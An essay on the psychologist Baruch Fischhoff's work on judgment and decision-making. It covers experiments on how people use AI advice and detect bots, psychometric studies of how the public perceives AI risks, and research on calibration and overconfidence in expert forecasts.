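# Baruch Fischhoff on risk perception, communication and decisions about AI

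## Who Fischhoff is and how he studies decisions, including decisions made with AI

Baruch Fischhoff (born 1946) is an American psychologist at Carnegie Mellon University in Pittsburgh who studies how people make decisions when they cannot be sure of the consequences. He helped to found research on risk perception, which asks why some hazards worry people more than others. For five decades he has also worked on two neighbouring problems: how well experts know the limits of their own knowledge, and how to tell the public about a danger in a form it can use. Nuclear power, vaccines, climate change and terrorism supplied many of his cases. AI came late and takes up a small part of his output, mainly a few studies of people who work beside a machine or try to spot one. The publication list on his faculty page, Carnegie Mellon University's *Baruch Fischhoff*, also has a 2019 letter to *Nature*,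 written with two colleagues, which argued that the "Moral Machine" experiment was no basis for policy. (The experiment was an online survey about whom a self-driving car should spare in a crash.)

Fischhoff grew up in Detroit and took a degree in mathematics and psychology at Wayne State University in 1967. A research job there introduced him to mathematical psychology, as Marcellus (2025) recounts in *Supporting People Facing Difficult Decisions with Baruch Fischhoff*. After about three years on Israeli kibbutzim, he went to the Hebrew University of Jerusalem to study under Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, who were then developing their account of the mental shortcuts people use to judge probabilities and the resulting errors. His Carnegie Mellon University curriculum vitae lists Kahneman as adviser for his master's thesis on subjective probability (1972) and Tversky as adviser for his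 doctorate (1975). His doctoral work was on hindsight. People who know how something turned out overestimate how foreseeable it was, and they tend not to notice that knowing the outcome has changed their judgment.

Fischhoff worked in Eugene, Oregon, from 1974, and at Decision Research, a small institute, from 1976 to 1987. There he, Paul Slovic and Sarah Lichtenstein ran many of the studies of perceived risk and of confidence that he became known for. He has been at Carnegie Mellon since 1987. He has also spent a good deal of time on government committees, including as founding chair of the US Food and Drug Administration's Risk Communication Advisory Committee (2007–2011) and as leader of a National Research Council committee on what behavioural science could offer intelligence analysts.

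Fischhoff published two books in 2025. *Decisions: Studying and Supporting People Facing Hard Choices* recounts the field's history through the choices it has studied. *Bounded Disciplines and Unbounded Problems* argues for reorganising universities so that specialists can stay good at their specialty and still work together on problems that belong to no single discipline. Neither publisher's description lists AI among the subjects. Penguin's page for *Decisions* names health, safety, the environment, disasters and national security, and Schweitzer's page for *Bounded Disciplines* comes closest with the word "technology". Fischhoff's experiments are a better source for his work on AI.

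### Three questions about a choice

Fischhoff works in decision science, which studies three questions about any choice. The normative question is how a person ought to choose, given what she wants and what she could know at the time. The textbook answer is to multiply the value of every possible consequence of each option by its probability, add up the results for each option, and pick the option with the largest total. The descriptive question is how people actually choose, which only observation and experiment can settle. The prescriptive question is what would bring actual choices closer to the ones people ought to make, such as better information, training, or a change in the options.

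The normative question of how people should decide has to come first, though discussions of technology often skip it. A researcher who sees people ignore a warning cannot call that a mistake until she knows how good the warning was and what they would have given up by heeding it. Likewise, saying that people trust AI too much or too little requires a standard for how much they should trust it. A bad outcome doesn't show that their level of trust was wrong, because a sensible choice can end badly, and hindsight then makes it look worse than it was.

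### Connect Four with an adviser

The clearest application of all three questions to AI is an experiment by Dunning, Fischhoff and Davis (2024), *When Do Humans Heed AI Agents' Advice? When Should They?* Participants each played ten games of Connect Four, in which two players drop discs into a grid and try to line up four. On each turn, the participant proposed a move, saw what an AI agent recommended, and then made the actual move. The agents were neural networks with a low, medium or high amount of training, and they gave their advice either as a plain recommendation or in probabilities. Each participant saw only one of the six combinations.

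Connect Four suits the normative question well because mathematicians solved the game in 1988. A computer can work out the best moves in any position, so researchers can check what a player should do. When the player and the agent choose different moves, the simplest rule is for the player to switch if the agent's move is more likely to be better, given everything the player has seen of the agent so far. Under that rule, the right amount of reliance depends on both the agent and the player, since a weak player has reason to defer to an agent that a strong player should overrule. Because participants committed to a move before they saw the advice, the experimenters could tell whether the advice had changed their minds or only matched the move they had already chosen.

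Participants missed the standard in both directions, relying too much on a highly trained agent and too little on less trained ones. With the highly trained agent, their play improved and then quickly levelled off because, as Dunning and colleagues put it, they relied on the agent "uncritically". A player who simply copies the agent can do no better than it does, and learns little from it. With the less trained agents, participants discarded mediocre advice that would still have helped them. This is the more surprising finding, since the usual worry is that people accept bad advice.

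The experiment's prescriptive question was whether an adviser that reports probabilities helps people decide when to listen to it. The display format made no difference to either skill or choices. Dunning and colleagues concluded that an agent's value depended on its skill and on whether users could learn from its advice, and that organisations using AI to support decisions must consider how people behave when they work with it.

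It is unclear how far these findings apply beyond Connect Four, which has fixed rules, no penalty for losing and a result within minutes. Most decisions in which people now use AI have none of those features. Ten games also gave people little time to get to know the agents. The agents only recommended moves, whereas current chatbots argue for their recommendations in fluent prose, and the experiment did not test how that affects trust. The most transferable part of the study is its method of setting a standard, measuring departures from it and then testing a remedy.

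### What a hospital could gain from a second opinion

An earlier study, which Fischhoff helped to design, examined whether an AI system gives people information they don't already have. This question comes before that of reliance, because people lose nothing by ignoring a system that adds nothing to what they know. In *Comparing the predictive ability of a commercial artificial intelligence early warning system*, Arnold, Davis and colleagues (2019) studied the question with physicians at a large American teaching hospital.

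The system was the Rothman Index, a commercial product that computes a running score of a patient's condition from vital signs, laboratory results, heart monitoring and nurses' assessments. On one or two days a week between July and December 2015, researchers asked interns at the end of the day shift to estimate the percent chance that each of their patients would need the rapid response team or a transfer to intensive care within 24 hours. They recorded the index's rating at the same time. This gave them paired predictions from 59 interns and the index for 1,874 patient-days, and the patient deteriorated on 35 of these (1.9%).

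Arnold and colleagues scored the interns and the index by the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. This is the probability that a randomly chosen patient who deteriorated had received a higher risk rating than a randomly chosen patient who did not, with ties counting half. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1. The interns scored 0.70 and the index 0.73, a difference that chance could easily explain. A statistical model that combined the two scored 0.78 according to the paper's results section, but 0.75 according to its summary.

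The more interesting finding is that the doctors and the index tended to flag different people.

| Who rated the patient high risk | Patient-days | Deteriorations | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both | 61 | 7 | 11.5% |
| Physician only | 161 | 6 | 3.7% |
| Index only | 174 | 7 | 4.0% |
| Neither | 1,478 | 15 | 1.0% |

The physicians' high-risk list caught 13 of the 35 deteriorations and the index's list caught 14. A hospital that acted on both lists would have caught 20, but it would have had to watch 396 patient-days instead of the 222 that the physicians marked. The other 15 deteriorations happened to patients on neither list.

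Whether the longer list is worth having is a value judgment that can't be settled by an accuracy score. Among patients whom only one side flagged, there were 322 uneventful patient-days and 13 deteriorations, so checking these patients is worthwhile if the benefit of catching one deterioration outweighs the burden of about 25 unneeded checks. The figure is about 8 for patients both sides considered high-risk and nearly 100 for patients neither side flagged. Staff on a ward that is short of nurses could reasonably act on the same predictions differently from staff on a ward that has enough.

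The study has several limitations. It included only 35 events, and the confidence intervals are wide. The interns were treating the patients whose outcomes they forecast, so an intern who foresaw a problem and prevented it would have made her own prediction look wrong. The researchers also decided after the fact how to convert the index's colours and flags into risk levels, and they chose a method to show the index at its best. The results cover one product at one hospital in 2015 and are not evidence about clinical AI today.

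More important for the question of trust, informal polling suggested that the doctors never consulted the index, although it was available in the patient's record. The study therefore measures how much could be gained by combining the doctors' judgments with the index effectively, but not whether a busy intern who saw both numbers would gain anything. The Connect Four players had an easier version of that task and did it poorly. Arnold and colleagues were also cautious, noting that such warning systems had not been shown to reduce deaths, cardiac arrests or length of stay among adult patients.

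### Telling a bot from a person

In the third line of work, people have to recognise a machine rather than use its advice. In *Duped by Bots* (2022), Kenny, Fischhoff and colleagues asked people to judge whether social media personas belonged to humans or to bots, which are accounts run by software. They analysed the answers with signal detection theory, which measures people's ability to tell bots from humans separately from their tendency to answer "bot". A plain percentage of correct answers mixes the two.

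Sensitivity is how well a person can tell bots from humans. If H is the share of bots that she correctly calls bots and F is the share of humans that she wrongly calls bots, then sensitivity is d′ = z(H) − z(F), where z converts a share into a position on the normal curve. A d′ of zero means that she cannot tell them apart. The criterion, c = −½[z(H) + z(F)], measures how much evidence she wants before she will say "bot". In an invented example, someone who calls 60% of bots and 30% of humans bots has a d′ of about 0.78 and a slightly positive c, so she leans towards answering "human". Two people with the same d′ can have very different criteria, and they need different help. Telling someone to be more suspicious lowers her criterion, so she catches more bots but also accuses more humans, and she gets no better at telling them apart.

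On average, participants had modest sensitivity and leaned towards answering "human". Kenny and colleagues interpret this as a greater aversion to mistaking bots for humans than the reverse, which is puzzling, because leaning towards "human" normally means missing more bots to avoid misjudging real people. Sensitivity was higher among people with stronger analytical reasoning, and when the persona's politics were opposed to the participant's own. People seem to look harder at accounts they disagree with. Participants who reported more experience with social media did worse, which is the most surprising of these results. The comparisons were exploratory and the experience was self-reported, so they don't show that time online impairs judgment, but they do count against the idea that users will learn to spot bots simply by being around them.

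In a follow-up study, *Improving Social Bot Detection Through Aid And Training* (2023), Kenny and colleagues found that people got better at detecting bots when interventions gave them information, but not when they received only a warning. That fits the theory, since a warning alone alerts people to the danger without explaining what to look for.

Like the hospital study, this research is now partly out of date. The first paper appeared in February 2022, months before ChatGPT, and the bots in such studies did not adapt to the people judging them. The detection rates probably no longer hold, but there is less reason to think that the political blind spot has gone away.

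### How competent are people?

Fischhoff, a student of Kahneman and Tversky, whose experiments made human error famous, calls himself "an optimist" about ordinary judgment. According to Marcellus, his research has generally found that people do fairly well in challenging circumstances, and that popular accounts often exaggerate their failings. Fischhoff has also remarked that "finding hard decisions difficult can be a sign of wisdom." He was talking about hard choices in general, with examples from energy policy, national security, health care and education, and did not extend the claim to decisions made with AI.

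The way psychologists design experiments is a good reason for this optimism. To learn how people make a judgment, they choose tasks on which people get it wrong, much as vision researchers use illusions. The failures are real, but their rate in the laboratory can't be used to estimate how common they are in everyday life.

Recent evidence on AI advice supports that argument but also shows its limits. In one experiment in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"* (2026), 876 people answered questions with or without AI advice on the screen, and with or without something at stake. Advice made them much less willing to withhold judgment. With nothing at stake, it also lowered the share of correct answers by about 20 percentage points. Stakes cut that loss to about 13 points but did not make people more willing to admit that they didn't know. Advice can only lower accuracy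 that much if it is often wrong, so the 20-point loss applies to unreliable advice rather than to AI use in general.

*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* gives some reason for optimism about people's ability to tell good AI advice from bad. In one condition of the experiment, people first decided for themselves whether two faces matched, and saw the AI's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They kept their answer about 84% of the time when they were right and the AI was wrong, and switched about 59% of the time when they were wrong and the AI was right. That is fairly good for people with no outside way to check, but their overall performance was not significantly better than when the advice appeared in the ordinary way.

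Fischhoff's own evidence is harder for an optimist to account for. Nobody designed the Connect Four agents to mislead. Participants had to think of a move before they saw the advice, and they had ten games to learn how good their adviser was, yet they still relied too much on the strong agents and too little on the weak ones. This may be compatible with his general view, because judging an unfamiliar adviser is a different skill from making hard choices well, and it depends on information that people may lack. Marcellus reports that *Decisions* treats knowing the limits of experts' judgment as crucial to empowering people. Someone who asks a chatbot about a medical symptom or a contract often has less information than the players had, because she may never find out whether the answer was right.

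## What makes a risk feel serious, and how the public sees AI

Some hazards alarm people far more than others that kill as many or more. In the 1970s Fischhoff and his colleagues at Decision Research developed the standard way to measure this, using hazards such as pesticides, surgery and nuclear power. Other researchers later applied the same scales to AI. Fischhoff's AI studies, described above, looked at how people use or recognise machines and did not measure how much people fear them.

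### Starr's attempt to read acceptable risk from the past

The method began as a reply to Chauncey Starr, then dean of engineering at the University of California, Los Angeles. In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), Starr asked how much risk society would accept in return for a technology's benefits. He inferred the answer from the risks it already accepted, assuming that societies reach a tolerable balance by trial, error and correction. Economists call this approach revealed preference. According to Quest Consultants' *Risk Acceptance Criteria or “How Safe is Safe Enough?”*, he measured risk as deaths per person per hour of exposure and compared it with the average yearly benefit to each person involved.

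*The Psychometric Study of Risk Perception*, by Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, restates two rules that Starr drew from the figures. The first is that acceptable risk rises roughly with the cube of the benefit, so people will tolerate about eight times the risk from an activity that is twice as beneficial. The second is that, for the same benefit, people accept about 1,000 times more risk from something they choose to do, such as skiing, than from something imposed on them, such as preservatives in food.

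The premise is weak because people who live with a risk may have weighed it and found it worthwhile, but they may also never have known about it or been offered anything safer. Death statistics don't distinguish between these cases. Because of such doubts, Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and two colleagues asked people directly what they thought of the risks around them. Their 1978 paper, "How Safe Is Safe Enough?", founded the psychometric paradigm, which measures perceived risk by having people rate many hazards on the same set of scales.

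### Thirty hazards and nine qualities

The 76 participants were members of the League of Women Voters in Oregon and some members' husbands. They judged 30 activities and technologies, including bicycles, swimming, food colouring, handguns, motor vehicles and nuclear power. Fox-Glassman and Weber (2016) repeated the study with nearly the same wording and described how it worked in *What makes risk acceptable?*

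In the first task, some participants judged the benefits of the 30 items and others judged the risk of dying from them. Each group had to ignore what the other was judging. Participants put the items in order, gave the lowest a score of 10 and scored the rest in proportion, so that a 20 meant twice the risk or benefit of the lowest item.

All participants then said whether the present risk of each item was acceptable, too high, or lower than it needed to be, and by what factor it should change. "Acceptable" meant that extra safety would not be worth what it would take to achieve. Dividing an item's perceived risk by this factor gives its acceptable level. In the repeat study, motor vehicles scored 50 for risk and participants wanted them 7.9 times safer, so the acceptable level was 6.3.

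Finally, participants rated every item from 1 to 7 on nine qualities that might explain their judgments, such as whether people take the risk voluntarily, whether scientists understand it, and whether it kills people one at a time or in large numbers.

Participants called the risk too high in half of their judgments and acceptable in 40%. Perceived risk and perceived benefit were almost unrelated. Acceptable risk rose with benefit, as Starr had predicted, but the correlations were only 0.42 among people who had judged risks and 0.31 among those who had judged benefits. Of the nine qualities, only dread and the likelihood that a mishap would be fatal correlated significantly with perceived risk, each at about 0.65 in size. The correlation for voluntariness, which Starr had emphasized, was 0.08. That doesn't refute him, since his claim was about the risks people accept, not the ones they perceive.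 But Slovic and his co-authors concluded from this and later surveys that familiarity, control, catastrophic potential, fairness and knowledge also affect what people will accept.

### How the nine qualities became two

Ratings on many of the nine scales rise and fall together. For instance, people who call a hazard new usually also say that science understands it poorly. Researchers use factor analysis to look for a few underlying dimensions that could explain these overlaps. Each scale gets a loading on each dimension, which works like a correlation. A loading near 1 or −1 means that the scale and the dimension carry much the same information, and a loading near 0 means that they are unrelated. Fox-Glassman and Weber compared the 1978 loadings with their own, from data they collected in 2013.

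| A high rating means | 1978, first factor | 1978, second factor | 2013, first factor | 2013, second factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Involuntary | 0.89 | 0.03 | 0.64 | 0.65 |
| Delayed | 0.70 | −0.45 | 0.83 | −0.18 |
| Unknown to those exposed | 0.88 | −0.39 | 0.98 | 0.03 |
| Unknown to science | 0.88 | −0.28 | 0.85 | −0.10 |
| Controllable | −0.83 | −0.24 | −0.34 | −0.88 |
| Old | −0.87 | 0.14 | −0.88 | −0.31 |
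| Catastrophic | 0.62 | 0.55 | −0.18 | 0.85 |
| Dreaded | 0.67 | 0.60 | −0.20 | 0.90 |
| Certain to be fatal | 0.11 | 0.91 | −0.70 | 0.67 |

In the 1978 study, the two factors accounted for 80% of the variation. Fischhoff and his colleagues called them "technological risk", which took in nearly every quality, including dread, and "severity", which was mostly about whether a mishap would kill. In later studies, with larger and more varied sets of hazards, the qualities separated more cleanly into the two factors that textbooks describe. These are dread risk, which includes being catastrophic, fatal, uncontrollable and feared, and unknown risk, which includes being new, unobservable, delayed and poorly understood by science. Some studies also found a third factor, the number of people exposed.

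The 2013 figures come from 75 American adults recruited online. They ranked the 30 items by risk much as the Oregon group had, with a rank correlation of 0.83, although nuclear power had dropped from the extreme of the unknown scale to tenth place. Acceptable risk no longer rose with benefit, so the modest support for Starr's first rule disappeared. People also no longer wanted the largest cuts in the risks they rated highest. They gave handguns the top risk score, 77, but on average wanted that risk kept at about its current level. Both samples were small, and an Oregon civic group in the 1970s is an odd baseline for the nation in 2013, so it is hard to say how much of the difference came from a change in attitudes.

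In another 2013 result that bears on AI, perceived risk rose with dread but fell with unknown risk, meaning how new and poorly understood a hazard is. The items people rated riskiest tended to be familiar ones that they dreaded.

Unfamiliarity matters more once something goes wrong. Slovic and his co-authors asked 78 students to imagine, for each of 30 hazards, an accident that killed one or two people, and to rate how much it would serve as a warning of worse to come. These ratings correlated at 0.58 with dread, 0.71 with unknown risk and 0.92 with the two combined. The 1979 reactor accident at Three Mile Island fits the pattern. It killed nobody at the time, but it suggested that the people running reactors did not fully understand them, and the consequences for the nuclear industry were enormous. The students did not rate AI, but it is reasonable to guess that a small AI accident would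 alarm people in the same way.

### Why experts and the public rank hazards differently

An engineer and a member of the public may disagree about a hazard because they have different estimates of how many people it kills, or because they agree on the number but mean different things by "risk". Better data can settle only the first kind of dispute.

In *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events* (1978), Lichtenstein, Slovic, Fischhoff and colleagues asked students and members of the League of Women Voters to estimate how often each of 41 causes of death occurs. Participants overestimated the rare causes and underestimated the common ones. Some estimates were also too high or too low compared with those for equally common causes. Possible reasons include how often people hear of a cause and how easily they can remember or imagine it. Telling participants to avoid these influences did not help. There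 is less evidence for the popular claim that people's errors simply mirror news coverage.

Mistakes of this sort can't explain the whole disagreement. Slovic and his co-authors report that experts' ratings of risk closely follow annual deaths. Laypeople can estimate annual deaths somewhat as the technical estimates do. Their ratings of *risk*, however, differ even from their own estimates of deaths, because they also consider whether a hazard could cause a catastrophe or harm future generations. Someone can therefore call nuclear power very risky without overestimating how many people it kills in a normal year. Fischhoff used the heading "Laypeople and Experts Are Speaking Different Languages" for this point in a guide to risk controversies published by the National Academies.

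Fischhoff, Stephen Watson and Chris Hope treated risk as a weighted sum, R = Σ wᵢxᵢ, where each x is the amount of one kind of harm and each w is how much that harm matters. Their example, which compared energy technologies, counted deaths among the public, deaths among workers, illness, and the public's concern, divided into dread and unknown risk. Suppose one technology kills ten workers a year and another kills six members of the public. The first is riskier if all deaths count equally (10 to 6), but the second is riskier if a death among the public counts double (12 to 10). Scientists can estimate the amount of each harm, but they have no special authority to set the weights.

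So a high dread rating doesn't show that a fear is mistaken or that the danger is large. It may reflect a true belief about what could happen, together with a defensible view that catastrophes deserve extra weight. In 2013, people rated commercial aviation 4.49 out of 7 for dread and motor vehicles only 2.56, although cars kill far more Americans. They were right that a single plane crash can kill hundreds of people, but anyone who concluded that flying was the more dangerous way to travel would have been wrong. Likewise, people's dread of AI doesn't show whether it could cause a catastrophe or how likely that is. Both depend on the systems and the people who control them.

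### Where people place AI

Carbone, Marcatto and colleagues (2025), in *Perceiving Digital Threats and Artificial Intelligence*, applied a version of the 1978 procedure to generative AI. In April 2025 they asked 300 Italian workers, about half of them in information technology, to rate seven digital hazards for overall riskiness and on nine qualities. Generative AI was the only one high on both dread and unknown risk. Malware, phishing, and identity or password theft were high on dread but familiar.

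Yet participants rated generative AI and ordinary internet browsing as the least risky of the seven hazards, which agrees with the 2013 result. Ratings of overall riskiness rose with dread for all seven hazards but were only weakly related to unknown risk, so AI's unfamiliarity added little to how risky it seemed.

"High dread" could also mislead here, because dread was moderate for all of the hazards. The score was an average that included how many people are exposed to the risk, so a very popular product could score fairly high without frightening anyone. Carbone and colleagues defined generative AI for participants as software that produces text, images and video, with ChatGPT among the examples, so we can learn little from the results about how people regard autonomous weapons or the possibility that humans lose control of AI.

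A larger German survey, reported by Brauner, Glawe and colleagues (2024) in *Mapping Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, covered a much wider range of possibilities. Each of the 1,100 participants rated a random 15 of 71 short statements about what AI might do within ten years. They rated each one for likelihood, personal risk, usefulness, and whether the development would be positive or negative. A journal version followed in 2025, and Dolan (2025) described it for general readers in *A major new study charts the surprising ways people weigh AI’s risks*.

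On a scale where zero is neutral, the average statement scored +35% for risk, −5% for benefit and −20% for overall value. People rated misuse by criminals, surveillance of private life and AI deciding the course of wars as the riskiest. They were most positive about AI that improves health, at +24%. How likely they thought a development was had no significant relation to how good or bad they thought it would be. An average over 71 statements depends heavily on which statements the researchers chose, so the differences between topics are more informative than the overall averages.

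Perceived benefit predicted the overall verdict better than perceived risk did. In a regression on both, benefit had a standardised weight of 0.71 and risk −0.50, and together they accounted for 96% of the differences between statements. That figure is less impressive than it sounds because it describes averages for 71 statements, not individual opinions, and because asking whether something is useful comes close to asking whether it is positive. The survey measured attitudes, not behaviour, and people often use things they disapprove of. Perceived risk still had a substantial effect on the verdict, so it would be wrong to conclude that the public will overlook AI's dangers if the products are useful enough.

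In the German data, the riskier a statement seemed, the less useful people found it (a correlation of −0.52). The 1978 study found no such link. The difference may be partly due to study design. In 1978, one group judged risk and another judged benefit, and each was told to ignore the other factor. Brauner's participants rated both, one after the other, so a general liking or disliking could influence both answers. The statements were also less neutral than an item like "bicycles", since few people would look for the benefits of AI "misused by criminals".

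Like the public, AI experts give benefit more weight than risk in their overall judgments of AI, but they give risk significantly less weight than the public does, according to *Perception Gaps in Risk, Benefit, and Value Between Experts and Public* (2024). The paper suggests that experts may be calmer because they know AI better, or that the public sees more negative coverage. The difference could also arise because people who find AI's risks troubling are less likely to make a career of it.

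### Whether the averages describe anyone

Most of these correlations compare hazards, not people. Researchers average everyone's ratings of each hazard, such as bicycles or nuclear power, and look for patterns in the averages. Even if dreaded hazards have higher average risk scores, this doesn't show that a person who dreads nuclear power more than her neighbour does will also think it riskier, though she may.

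Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein checked this with their own data, from 95 people who rated 30 hazards. Across hazards, perceived risk and the wish to reduce it correlated at 0.81. When they compared people's ratings of one hazard at a time, the average correlation fell to 0.43. Dread correlated with perceived risk at 0.20 or higher for only 13 of the 30 hazards, and six of the nine qualities showed essentially no relation to perceived risk. They called this "modest support" for applying their theory to individuals, which seems fair.

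Some of the drop has statistical causes. Averaging cancels out careless answers and personal habits in using a scale, both of which blur comparisons between individuals. And if everyone dreads a hazard equally, their dread of it can't correlate with anything. Gardner and colleagues avoided the second problem by looking for people who disagreed. They questioned 367 people, including Sierra Club members, carwash attendants and nuclear engineers, about nuclear power and found many of the relationships that had appeared across hazards. In 2005, Fischhoff returned to the issue with Henry Willis, Michael DeKay and Granger Morgan, comparing aggregate and individual analyses of how people perceive ecological risks.

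Researchers can also deal with differences between people by sorting them into types. *Latent Profiles of AI Risk Perception* (2026) does this for American adults, using a national Pew Research Center survey. Carbone and colleagues divided their Italian workers into four groups, from "Vigilant Realists", who found digital threats serious but understandable, to the "Anxious & Uncertain", who found them frightening and hard to understand. The groups were not very distinct, scoring 0.10 on a common measure of separation that runs from −1 to 1, so they are better read as regions of a continuum than as separate kinds of people.

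The scales are open to question because the researcher picks them. When Eric Johnson and Amos Tversky asked people how similar various hazards were, the answers often differed from what the rating scales implied. For instance, people grouped homicide with war and terrorism, although its ratings were very different. Slovic and his co-authors accepted the point and wrote that there is "no universal cognitive map" of risk. Studies of AI also vary in what they measure. *The Influence of Different Types of Trust, Perceived Objectivity, and Perceived Risk* concedes that people may not see AI as a hazard at all, and asks how subjective a task is and what would happen if the AI made an error.

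Even well-chosen scales may not fully explain why some risks feel more serious than others. The anthropologist Mary Douglas and the political scientist Aaron Wildavsky argued in 1982 that psychometric research neglects the social processes that determine which dangers a society fears. In their cultural theory, people's views of risk follow from their views of how society should be organised, so someone who distrusts big business will find industrial hazards especially threatening. Harry Otway and Kerry Thomas went further and claimed that disputes about risk are really about who gets to decide and who bears the burdens.

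Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein replied that knowing how people think about risk is useful for policy even if it can't resolve every question, and that the research can challenge political assumptions as well as support them. Their account is compatible with the one based on worldviews. Ratings can show that people see AI as hard to control, and worldviews may help to explain why. Someone who gives AI a high score for "uncontrollable" could be thinking of the software or of the companies that sell it, and the scale doesn't record which.

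## How far to trust expert forecasts, including forecasts about AI

How much people dread AI doesn't show how likely a catastrophe is, so governments and the public ask experts for probabilities. Fischhoff spent much of the 1970s studying how far to trust stated probabilities. His experiments asked people about trivia, reasons a car might not start, and a nineteenth-century war. None involved AI, so their implications for AI forecasts are inferences from his work, not claims he made.

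### Scoring a forecaster

A single forecast is hard to grade. If someone gives an event a 70% chance and it doesn't happen, she may still have judged the odds correctly. Over many forecasts, though, the events to which she gave 70% should happen about 70% of the time. This match between stated probabilities and how often the events occur is called calibration. To measure it, researchers group judgments by their stated probability and compute

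C = (1/N) Σ nₖ(pₖ − fₖ)²

For each group k, pₖ is the stated probability, fₖ is the share of judgments that proved right, and nₖ is the number of judgments, out of N in total. A score of zero is perfect, and larger groups count for more.

Suppose a forecaster gives a range of years for each of ten AI milestones and is 90% sure that each range contains the date. Six of the ten ranges turn out to contain it. Her judgments form a single group, so C = (0.9 − 0.6)² = 0.09. She is overconfident because she was 90% sure of each range but only 60% of them were right.

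A perfectly calibrated forecaster who makes ten predictions with 90% confidence would get six or fewer right only about 1.3% of the time. She would get eight or fewer right about 26% of the time, so a score of eight would be weak evidence of poor calibration. These figures assume that the ten outcomes are independent, which AI milestones are not. A forecaster who misjudges how fast computing gets cheaper may miss several dates for the same reason.

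A forecaster could be well calibrated and still tell us almost nothing, for example by giving ranges two centuries wide. Researchers therefore also use the Brier score, the average squared difference between each stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% scores 0.25.

### Extreme confidence and missing causes

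In *Knowing with certainty* (1977), Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein asked people two-choice questions, such as which of two causes of death kills more Americans, and had them give the odds that their answer was right. At odds of 100 to 1, people should have been right 99% of the time, but they were right 73% of the time. At a million to one, they were right about 90% of the time. They trusted their odds enough to risk money on them. *Reasons for Confidence* (Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports that, across several kinds of question, people were wrong on about 20% of the answers they called certain.

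A forecaster who gives million-to-one odds for or against an AI catastrophe is claiming as much certainty as those participants did. Such odds shouldn't be taken literally without a strong argument for them. But it would also be a mistake to replace a forecast of one in a million with one in ten, the participants' error rate. They were choosing between two answers, so guessing would have been right half the time, and forecasts of AI catastrophe have no comparable starting point.

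Forecasters can also go wrong by leaving things out. A fault tree is a diagram that sorts the possible causes of a failure into branches. For *Fault trees* (1978), the same three researchers drew one for a car that won't start, with branches such as the battery, the fuel system, vandalism and "all other problems". Some experienced mechanics saw the full tree, and others saw a version without three of the main branches. Both groups estimated how many of 100 failures belonged to each branch. In the shorter version, failures from the missing branches belonged under "all other problems", but that category grew only about half as much as it should have. People without the mechanics' experience did worse.

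The researchers also found that people judged a cause more important when the tree split it into two branches. Adding detail had only small effects. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, later tested why people neglect missing branches. A large part of the reason was that causes absent from the tree don't readily come to mind, but people were also unsure which branch a cause belonged to.

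A list of ways AI could cause a disaster is open to both errors. If it names cyberattacks, engineered viruses and loss of control, experts will probably give too little weight to everything else. If it splits cyberattacks into attacks on banks and attacks on power grids, experts may give cyberattacks too much weight. An organisation could check for this by giving different experts lists that are divided in different ways and comparing their totals.

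### Arguing against oneself

Koriat and his co-authors suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports the answer they have chosen. In their first experiment, volunteers recruited through a University of Oregon student newspaper answered ten two-choice questions in the ordinary way, then ten more after writing down every reason they could find for and against each answer. In the ordinary condition, the 68 people with usable data were 72% confident on average and got 63% right. When they wrote down reasons, they were 70% confident and got 67% right.

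In a second experiment, 200 people chose an answer, were asked to write only one or two reasons, and then gave a probability.

| What participants wrote | Calibration score without it | Calibration score with it |
|---|---|---|
| All reasons for and against both answers | 0.022 | 0.005 |
| One reason supporting their answer | 0.020 | 0.018 |
| One reason against their answer | 0.015 | 0.009 |
| One reason of each kind | 0.012 | 0.006 |

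Giving a supporting reason made no real difference, presumably because people were already thinking of one. Giving a contrary reason helped. The effect of giving one of each is less clear. The researchers treated it as a failure because the result was not statistically significant, but the score fell by 0.006, the same as with a contrary reason alone. But another 44 people who gave a reason for each possible answer before choosing showed no improvement. The safest conclusion is that contrary reasons help, and that nobody knows how much adding a supporting reason reduces the benefit.

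People also found it hard to think of reasons against their answers. The researchers excluded 11 of the 66 people in that group for writing only or mostly reasons in favour of their answer, although the improvement was still significant with them included. In the first experiment, confidence correlated at 0.66 with the strength of the first reason for the chosen answer and at −0.02 with the strength of the first reason against it.

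Asking someone to justify the date in her AI forecast will probably not improve the forecast. If she expects AI to outperform professionals by 2030, she should first write down the best reasons why it might take decades. Someone who expects it to take decades should first write down the best reasons why it might happen sooner.

### Are the test questions unfair?

A rival explanation is that overconfidence results from how researchers choose their questions. People often answer with a rule of thumb, such as assuming that the more famous of two cities is larger. If researchers pick many questions on which the rule fails, people will look overconfident even though the rule usually works in ordinary life. People are also most overconfident on the hardest questions and tend to be underconfident on very easy ones.

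The Oregon materials partly support this objection. In an earlier study, the proportion of people who answered correctly ranged from 32% to 97% across questions. Guessing would have achieved 50%, so at least some of the questions were misleading. We therefore can't use the overconfidence in these experiments to estimate how overconfident people are in general. The evidence for the benefit of contrary reasons is stronger, because Koriat and colleagues matched their sets of questions closely for difficulty.

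*The Psychology of Judgment and Decision Making* notes that bridge experts, professional oddsmakers and weather forecasters show little or no overconfidence. All of them regularly learn how their judgments turned out. Fischhoff and Lichtenstein found that people who received such feedback after each of 11 sessions of 200 questions became better at judging how likely they were to be right. Almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback, and it did not carry over to questions with different content. So an AI researcher who practises on trivia may not get better at forecasting AI.

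### What people think they knew all along

Feedback only helps people who remember what they used to believe. According to Scientific American's *The perils of hindsight judgment*, Fischhoff's doctoral work on hindsight grew out of a paper by the psychologist Paul Meehl that he came across in a seminar. In Fischhoff's 1975 study, participants read about historical events such as the 1814 war between the British and the Gurkhas of Nepal. The passage about the war was compatible with four outcomes. People who did not know the outcome gave a British victory a probability of about 34% on average, while people who had read that the British won gave it about 57%. Participants who knew the outcome couldn't set it aside even when Fischhoff told them to answer as they would have without knowing it.

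In *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025), Fischhoff reviews studies that found the bias in medical diagnosis, patent evaluation, court judgments and safety engineering, among other places. Warning people about it has no discernible effect, but helping them reconstruct what they could have seen at the time might work better. He also treats the bias as a kind of overconfidence, since people who underestimate how much an event taught them may end up with "a seemingly surprise-free past portending a surprise-full future".

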